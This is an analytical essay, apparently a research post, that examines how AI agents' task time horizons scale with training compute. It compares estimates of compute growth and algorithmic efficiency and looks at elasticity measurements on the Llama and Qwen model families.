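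Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

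GPT-5 was not alone in this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some larger models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform them. Following OpenAI's record-setting models from GPT-2 to o3 gives a very uneven growth rate:

| From | To | Months | Increase in training compute | Growth a year |
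|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 15 | about 100x | about 40x |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 34 | about 70x | about 4.5x |
| GPT-4 | o3 | 25 | less than 3x | less than 1.7x |
| GPT-2 | o3 | 74 | up to about 21,000x | up to about 5x |

Training compute grew by an average of close to 5x a year over the whole period, so it is reasonable to combine that rate with the 207-day doubling time. Using it with the 89-day doubling time since 2024 is much less reasonable, because the training compute of the best agents grew far more slowly than 5x a year for much of that period.

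Suppose the agents' training compute grew 1.6x a year, but someone used the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which was 3.9x a year. If efficiency grew 3x a year, they would estimate that effective compute grew by 1.07 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.68, and their estimate of γ would be more than a third too low. The 3x figure is also doubtful for these years, since the new reasoning methods are a gain in efficiency.

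The definition of training compute has also become less clear. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

### The models of 2026

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although newer models have probably matched or exceeded it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. This fits Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying the chips were from the company's Grace Blackwell generation. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó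 GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source.

These details allow a rough estimate. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 100,000 chips at 15% to 35% utilization, the run would use between 3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The total could be up to twice that if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

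The high estimate for Astra, 9 × 10^26 FLOP, is 43 times GPT-4's training compute three and a half years earlier, or growth of 2.9x a year. The low estimate gives 2.1x, and doubling the high estimate to account for 8-bit arithmetic gives 3.6x. At 5x a year, training compute would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by then. This is weak evidence because the training time is unsourced, but that time would have to be wrong by a large factor for Astra to fit the 5x trend.

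### Research compute as an alternative

Estimating research compute avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require knowing how a company trained each model. Companies report or leak their spending more often than they publish FLOP counts. But spending figures give a total in dollars, and most of that money doesn't go to final training runs.

Epoch AI based its estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 on figures OpenAI showed investors. The figures included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, an expense OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the actual research expense in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. A tenth of that total went to final training runs, mostly for GPT-4.5, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

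Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The shares would be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments at OpenAI ran at half the utilization of final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP would be about 18%.

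To turn OpenAI's spending into FLOP for their series from 2018 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues inverted the cost model that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, had used to turn FLOP into dollars:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ price of a chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, one dollar buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A constant error in price or utilization would not change the estimated growth rate, but an error in how quickly compute gets cheaper would. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4x a year. If the compute used in those runs grew 4.2x a year, the compute bought per dollar grew about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's trend for hardware price-performance alone is 1.35x a year. Using 1.35x instead of 1.7x would lower the estimated growth of research compute by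 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which would raise the ratio of horizon growth to research compute growth from about 1 to about 1.2.

More recent data give a partial check on the series. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These totals grew 17x in two years, but they include the chips that serve users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research and development as the bulk of AI companies' compute spending, but OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. Research had a larger share in 2024, about 73% of spending, so OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total in 2025, by roughly 3x. Both this and the series are close to the time horizon's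 long-run growth of 3.4x a year.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula for the research compute ratio, γ × (1 + *k*), is exact if training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. They show that it also holds if each one's share of total compute is proportional to its effect on effective compute, and they consider both conditions plausible. But the condition on shares fails with their own numbers. With *k* at 0.95, the shares would have to be about equal, but they assume final runs use a tenth of the total.

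The formula depends on training and experimental compute growing together, which they apparently didn't do in 2025. OpenAI's research spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If training compute doubled each year while experimental compute quadrupled, effective compute would grow by 0.87 orders of magnitude a year, but the formula would give 1.12, making γ about a fifth too low.

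### Matching the compute to the horizon

Estimating how much a larger training run would extend the horizon with today's methods requires the training compute of the same models whose horizons METR measured. Whitfill and colleagues built such a sample from the non-Chinese models with compute estimates. If the horizons in this sample doubled every 207 days, their results imply that its training compute grew about 4x a year. Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year is a reasonable substitute over the long run, but a poor one for the period since 2023.

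Research compute suits a different question, which is how much faster or slower the time horizon of a company's models would grow if the company's budget grew faster or slower. For this question, the compute and time horizon data should come from the same company, which leaves fewer models to work with. Whitfill and colleagues used only OpenAI's models for their forecast because OpenAI had the most data on both.

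Dividing the industry's best time horizons by OpenAI's compute mixes data from different companies, since Anthropic has set several recent horizon records. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly a third less than OpenAI, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. But Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If a series started with OpenAI's models and ended with Anthropic's, that doubling would add about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year to horizon growth over seven years, or 8% of the long-run rate. Over two years, it would add 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, or 12% of the much faster rate since 2024.

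## Estimating how fast algorithms become more efficient

The worked example assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, but the evidence is consistent with anything from about 1.5x to 60x. If training compute grows 5x a year and the horizon doubles every 207 days, γ is 0.61 at the low end of that range and 0.21 at the high end. Disagreement about how fast training compute grows changes γ far less.

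### Converting a better method into compute

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with one method and finds that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50. A new method then scores 55 with the same compute. The old method would have needed 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, half an order of magnitude more, to reach 55, so the new method is 3.2 times as compute-efficient.

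That factor depends on the slope as much as on the improvement. If tenfold compute added only 5 points, the same 5-point improvement would equal a factor of 10 in compute. The slope is usually less certain than the improvement, because few developers publish a range of models trained with one method. Comparing a new method with a much older one also requires guessing how the older one would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with it.

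Researchers can avoid the guessing by holding performance fixed at a level the old method did reach. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They re-implemented 15 later models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year.

### Estimates from prediction error

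The usual source for 3x a year is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They started from a known scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. If a billion-parameter model from one year predicts text as well as a two-billion-parameter model from the year before, the effective size of a billion-parameter model has doubled. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two effective values' growth rates, in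 orders of magnitude.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means algorithms became 2.7x more efficient each year (1.8x to 6.3x). The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes the gains developers have since made from reinforcement learning.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, or only about 1.1x a year. Updated data also widens the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

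Some people are reassured by other estimates near 3x. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, including a guess of 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x for open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this last estimate as 3.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, and pools it with estimates for training.

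The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the price estimate reflects the cost of running models, not training them. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model on more text, but this may take more training compute to reach the same performance. Running efficiency and training efficiency can therefore grow at different rates, and only training efficiency counts toward effective compute.

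### Estimates from benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses benchmark performance instead of loss. It combines 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model. This score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so an efficiency estimate based on it should be more relevant than one based on loss to how time horizon grows with effective compute.

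They then did the same calculation as in the small example, estimating the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within a generation, the method was the same and only the compute varied. On average, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the capability score by 0.39. Among the best models of their time, the score at fixed compute rose by 0.30 a year. One year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as increasing training compute by 0.30 ÷ 0.39 = 0.77 orders of magnitude, or about 6x.

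The slope causes most of the uncertainty here too. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5x and 4x a year. In the third, Llama 3.1, extra compute raised the score much less, which raises the estimate to 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their overall range is 1x to 50x. When they followed the models with the best methods for their date instead of those with the highest scores, they got 9x.

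Two people who reviewed the evidence also made best guesses well above 3x. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland found that most estimates at fixed performance were roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year, but his overall best guess was 6.3x. Anson Ho, who was lead author on both papers above, wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI. His best guess there is 10x when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and he says the number might change from day to day.

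*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives the lowest of the recent results. It finds that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. If both figures cover the same period, efficiency gained about a quarter of an order of magnitude for each order of magnitude of compute. With compute growing 5x a year, efficiency would grow about 1.5x a year. But this estimate leaves out methods that only one developer has, and the paper finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability. The developers that set horizon records probably gained a good deal from their own methods, so 1.5x is likely too low for them.

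### Catching up is faster than advancing

Once one developer reaches a capability, others usually match it with much less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, measured the speed of this *catch-up* in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and set thresholds five points apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fit a line through these records. The training compute needed to reach a given score falls 16x a year on the median line, and 57x a year in an average that gives more weight to the thresholds with better data.

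Individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year because many of them are based on only a handful of models. The method can also give absurd results when an inefficient model happens to be first. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that to a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Choosing the lowest compute estimate at each threshold also tends to select estimates that are too low.

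One reader of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the analysis, objected in the comments that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the results, since both had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. A rerun without them lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader and the post's writer ended up largely agreeing, and both expected that by September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, with 13 to 20 times less training compute.

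Catch-up is probably much faster than 3x a year, but part of that speed comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation looks like a big efficiency gain because the small model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger one. It helps far less in building the first model with a new capability, since there is no better model to copy.

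Another part comes from reasoning. MIRI scored models at their highest reasoning setting, which uses more compute for each answer. One of its checks compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen3 model came out 7.5 months later and did better with a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a 40x gain in training efficiency per year. But it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

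### Which estimate belongs in the ratio

The horizon trend follows the best agents at each date, so the ratio should use the efficiency gains that helped those agents do things no earlier model could do, not catch-up rates. The estimate should also include gains from post-training, apply to long software tasks, and cover the same years and models as the horizon data. No published estimate meets all these criteria.

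The last column of the table shows how much the choice affects γ, assuming training compute grows 5x a year and the horizon doubles every 207 days.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain a year | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8–6.3) | 0.47 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6x (1–50) | 0.36 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, all training | 10x (2–50) | 0.31 |
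| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 0.28 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57x | 0.22 |

A long-run growth rate of 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable for algorithmic efficiency. The lower figure fits the earlier years better, when nearly all training was pretraining. Using 10x instead of 3x lowers the estimated gain in time horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute from 2.8x to 2.1x.

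Forecasters still often use 3x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from more investment and 3x from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10x. With 6x for algorithms, effective compute would grow more than 20x a year. Neither choice is wrong on its own, but a forecaster who takes γ and effective compute growth from different sources can easily combine a γ calculated at 3x with growth calculated at 6x. Using the table's figures, this mismatch would predict that the time horizon grows about 4.7x a year, even though the trend used to calculate γ is 3.4x.

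### Deriving efficiency from the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues have an estimate that seems to meet the requirements better than any in the table. It includes post-training, and it measures efficiency on METR's tasks. They got it by rearranging the formula for γ:

yearly growth of efficiency = (yearly growth of the horizon ÷ γ) − yearly growth of training compute

With the γ of 0.454 that they measured on families of models, this gives about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x. In natural logarithms, the estimate is 1.265, with an interval of 0.667 to 3.614.

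This estimate can't be used to calculate γ, because they assumed a value of γ to get it. The horizon's long-run growth is 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, and their result implies that training compute grows about 4.2x a year. At those rates, a starting γ of 0.3 would have given efficiency growth of 14x a year, and 0.6 would have given 1.8x. Calculating γ from either efficiency figure would return the value they started with, whether or not it was right.

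Whitfill and colleagues note that the 3.5x closely matches the loss-based estimate. Comparing it with an estimate from other data is a fair test, but a weak one, because an interval of 2x to 37x would have been consistent with almost everything in the table. The loss-based estimate also leaves out post-training, so the two shouldn't match exactly if post-training contributed much.

The benchmark-based estimate has a subtler version of the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues effectively divide the growth of the capability score by the slope they measured on Llama models, then subtract the growth of training compute. Calculating γ adds that growth back, so it cancels. γ then equals the Llama slope multiplied by how much the horizon rises per point of capability score.

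Their own conversion from score to horizon gives a γ of 0.62 with the average slope and 0.44 with the slope from Llama 3.1 alone, regardless of how fast training compute grew. The 0.36 in the table is lower because it uses the 207-day doubling time, while their capability trend implies a doubling time of about four months. The calculation is still informative, since the slope and the conversion are both measurements. But it isn't independent of γ as measured on model families, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as confirmation. Of the frontier estimates in the table, only the loss-based one avoids this problem, and loss is the measure furthest from long software tasks.

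### Do better methods help equally at every scale?

All of these estimates treat efficiency as a single multiplier that applies at every scale of compute. In the small example, the new method's multiplier was 3.2 at 10^24 FLOP, and the calculation assumes it would also be 3.2 at 10^21 or 10^27 FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, most of the smaller improvements since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they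 made almost no difference to how steeply loss fell with compute.

They extrapolate to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360x over 2012 methods, or 2.1x a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of this gain on a log scale, and both help more at larger scales.

The estimate for about 10^22 FLOP is a very long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and estimated more than 20,000x. Older data don't settle the matter either, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their equation predicted held-out models about as well with varying scaling exponents as with a single multiplier.

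If efficiency does depend on scale, its growth rate depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs because the models are getting larger, but stays constant at about 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

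The horizon trend begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest gain in the 3,360x came before the trend started. The remaining gains are about 3.7x from the better balance and 2.6x from the smaller improvements, which multiply to roughly 10x between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5x a year. If efficiency grew faster than this during the horizon trend, something these experiments left out must be responsible, and data is the obvious candidate.

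*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly compared the gains from better models and better data. It used model designs from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and datasets from a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit to a carefully filtered 2025 collection from the whole web. Most of the improvement came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI argues that better data, unlike scale-dependent methods, can explain why capabilities improved during a recent year in which training compute hardly grew.

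The answer changes what γ means. In the extreme case, efficiency grows 3x a year only because training compute grows 5x a year. A developer who used ten times as much compute with unchanged methods would then get 48 times as much effective compute, and a horizon 5.8 times as long instead of 2.8. But if training compute stopped growing, efficiency would stop growing too. Measurements on model families are some evidence against this case. Methods are fixed within a family, so any benefit of scale should already be included in the family's slope, and Whitfill and colleagues found a slope close to 2.8x per tenfold increase in compute.

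*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another extreme, in which capabilities are proportional to

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is the smaller of the two, this is the usual product of algorithms and compute. When T is smaller, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, and tenfold compute counts as a hundredfold. The paper also offers a less pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up, in which case they might look for other kinds of improvement if compute stopped growing.

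### Do they help equally on every task?

Efficiency gains differ between tasks partly because some tasks are harder than others. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because early methods could have reached it with a little more compute. Those methods might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard threshold, so algorithms get nearly all the credit there. Hernandez and Brown made a similar point about new capabilities, for which the efficiency gain can be extremely large. The newest agents stand out from earlier ones on tasks that take people many hours, and nobody knows how much compute GPT-2's methods would have needed to complete those tasks, or whether any amount would have been enough.

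Data is another reason. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models look efficient partly because developers train them on material that resembles the benchmarks. He compares Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably recalls more from obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found signs of specialisation. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability score predicted, and worse on one that uses images.

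Developers have put a lot of effort into programming, so algorithmic efficiency has probably grown faster on METR's tasks than on benchmarks in general. If it grew 10x a year on METR's tasks rather than the general 6x, effective compute for software tasks would have grown 50x a year instead of 30x, and γ would be 0.31 instead of 0.36.

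## Measuring the gain when only model size and data change

Model families let us measure γ without estimating algorithmic efficiency. Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, all trained by the same method. Algorithmic efficiency is the same across such a family, so effective compute varies only with training compute. A family should form a straight line with slope γ on a chart of log horizon against log training compute. A later family trained with better methods should form a parallel, higher line.

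A family can also show whether γ is constant, which trends over time can't show alone. Whitfill and colleagues had argued that γ must be constant, because the time horizon and research compute had both grown at steady rates and their model links the two. They tested this prediction on two families. As they point out, finding a constant γ would not confirm the rest of their model, because many other models also have one.

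### The Llama and Qwen experiment

The families were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which together span about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues chose them because the training method hardly changes from one size to the next. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using the method from METR's comparison of domains. They also ran Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they say these results deserve less weight. They left the smallest Qwen model out of the results for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because even the next size up scored little better than guessing.

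This gave 30 data points. A model's imputed horizon can be long on one benchmark and short on another, so they let each family have a separate constant on each benchmark but fitted a single slope to everything:

log horizon = constant for that family and benchmark + γ × log training compute

The "shared-slope R²", the share of the variation around those constants that the single slope explains, was 0.906. It would equal 1 only if all the lines were perfectly straight and parallel.

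The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text. The larger models therefore had more parameters but no more data, whereas frontier developers have probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant. The smallest Llama model was trained on far more data relative to its parameters than is optimal for the compute used.

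Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this with the Chinchilla formula, a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and data. They predicted each model's loss, calculated the least compute that could reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and data, and plotted the horizon against that compute. With the formula's published constants, the adjustment for Llama 3.1 is roughly as follows.

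| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed at the best balance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

After the adjustment, the step from 8B to 70B is a 17-fold increase in compute instead of a 9-fold one, and the step from 70B to 405B is 5.3-fold instead of 5.8-fold. Horizon therefore rises less steeply with compute over the first step and slightly more steeply over the second, which straightens the line. The shared-slope R² rose to 0.949.

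The slope of the adjusted line is 0.454, so a tenfold increase in training compute with unchanged methods multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, which is about 1.5 doublings. The figure applies when a developer keeps the balance between parameters and data constant.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a steeper slope than this, 0.694 (R² = 0.73), which includes the effect of better algorithms. The difference between the two slopes implies that each order of magnitude of compute came with about half an order of magnitude of efficiency. The post's slope for four GPT models would imply only about an eighth of an order of magnitude. That is implausibly little next to the other estimates of algorithmic progress, and a slope from four points can easily be off by that much.

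### How reliable the slope is

The imputation affects γ directly, because METR's shortcut for benchmarks with only an overall score uses an assumed β of 0.6. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally long and a larger model raises the score from 50% to 80%. With β at 0.6, the horizon has grown 5-fold. If β is actually 1.2, the horizon has grown only 2.2-fold, and a γ calculated from the assumed value is double the true one.

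METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The true β there is much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut made horizons appear to grow faster than they did. METR also warns of large errors when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. The smallest and largest models in a family are most likely to have such horizons, and they also have the most influence on the slope and on whether the line appears to bend. The slopes were fairly similar across benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring but can't rule out an error that pushes them all in the same direction.

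The effective sample is also smaller than 30 points. The two families contain only about ten models, most of which appear several times, and models in the same family share whatever is unusual about its training. Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence comes from "only 2 model scale-ups" and don't consider it decisive.

Both families date from 2024 and consist of non-reasoning models. One commenter on the forum post argued that the slope will probably change once reinforcement learning takes up as much of the training budget as pretraining. Another objected to adding the two kinds of compute together, since the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie above a line through the GPT models. The 0.454 is an estimate for pretraining, and the gain could be quite different if a developer instead uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

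### Does the line bend?

An R² of 0.949 says less about straightness than one might think. Almost any curve that rises steadily over four orders of magnitude is close to some straight line. As a robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a more flexible form:

log horizon = constant + b × (C^ρ − 1) ÷ ρ

C is the adjusted training compute, and γ at any point on the curve is b × C^ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes the earlier straight line. If ρ is negative, γ falls as compute grows. The estimate of ρ was negative, and R² rose to 0.972.

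The extra parameter cuts the unexplained variation from 5.1% with the straight line to 2.8%. Because the data cover only ten models from two families, this is much weaker evidence of a bend than the strong evidence 30 independent points would provide, and Whitfill and colleagues treat it as weaker evidence.

Even a slight bend would matter for the ratio. If ρ = −0.05, for example, γ falls by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. If γ averages 0.454 over the four orders of magnitude, it starts at 0.57 and ends at 0.36, and the gain per tenfold increase falls from 3.7x to 2.3x. The average of 2.8x would then overestimate the gain for the next model in the family. This form also implies that the horizon approaches a maximum as compute grows. The data don't support a specific maximum, so extrapolating the curve far would be unwise.

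The history of frontier models is evidence against a strong bend. If γ fell as effective compute grew, horizon growth would have slowed after 2019 under steady growth in effective compute, but it sped up. Faster algorithmic progress could have hidden such a bend, but only by more than offsetting it.

The horizon scale could also produce a bend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of its difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Llama 3.1 405B had broadly similar ability. The top of the Llama family therefore probably falls inside the kink on METR's tasks, where a steady rise in ability may not produce a steady rise in log horizon.

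### Other families

Measuring more model families would settle much of this, but later work has mostly reused the same experiment. For example, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the power law between horizon and training compute, and notes that some of the horizons come from benchmark scores. Other groups have measured model families in different units, and some of their results can be converted into an elasticity.

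The three Llama generations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are one example. Ho and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of METR's horizon rises by 3.69 for each point of their capability score. Multiplying 3.69 by the slope of score against log compute for each generation gives that generation's γ.

| Family | What rises with scale | Elasticity | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
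| Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | Time horizon, mostly imputed, against adjusted compute | 0.454 | 2.8x |
| LLaMA (Ho and colleagues) | Capability score, converted to horizon | 0.66 | 4.6x |
| Llama 2 (Ho and colleagues) | Capability score, converted to horizon | 0.74 | 5.5x |
| Llama 3.1 (Ho and colleagues) | Capability score, converted to horizon | 0.44 | 2.8x |

Both estimates for Llama 3.1 use the same models, so their close match is not independent support. The match is also partly luck, because Ho and colleagues used actual training compute, and adjusting it as in the earlier table would lower their figure to about 0.39.

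The two older generations have clearly steeper slopes than Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 also used the most compute, so this is consistent with γ falling with scale, although Llama 2 has a steeper slope than the smaller LLaMA. The conversion probably inflates all three figures, because Ho and colleagues fitted it to models from different years, and developers put increasing effort into programming over that time. The horizon on software tasks therefore rose faster per point of general capability than it would within a model family.

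*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a much lower exponent for the point at which extended reasoning stops being reliable. That limit rises from 20 for Llama-3.1-8B to 28 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 19 to 28 between two Qwen models. It grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.16, or 1.4x for a model ten times as large. According to the paper, the number of attention heads, an architectural feature that grows with model size, explains the four results equally well. The limit is also a different quantity from METR's horizon, so the low exponent is only a reason not to assume that "horizon" elasticities carry over from one definition to another.

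In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which length is almost the only difficulty. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. The larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, though even Qwen3-32B fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

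Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, whereas the fit for Llama and Qwen was concave. They did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

### Why a power law is plausible

Their paper also contains a simple argument for why the time horizon might follow a power law. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes an error on each step with probability ε, and any error ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the horizon in steps:

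n = ln(q) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) ÷ ε

At 50% success, the horizon is about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step. An agent with a 1% error rate can do about 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate can do about twice as many. If ε falls as a power of training compute, the horizon in steps rises as the same power. The horizon in human time does too, as long as each step takes people about the same amount of time.

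With γ at 0.454, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate to 35% of its previous value. For a model that starts with a 1% error rate, accuracy on single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.65%, but the horizon would grow from 69 steps to 197. The illusion in the paper's title is that such progress looks negligible on short questions, when it can nearly triple the length of task a model completes.

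The argument also depends on errors falling as a power of compute, which Fogelson and colleagues suggest follows from how prediction loss falls. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, and when errors are rare, the chance of getting a short question wrong is roughly proportional to that part.

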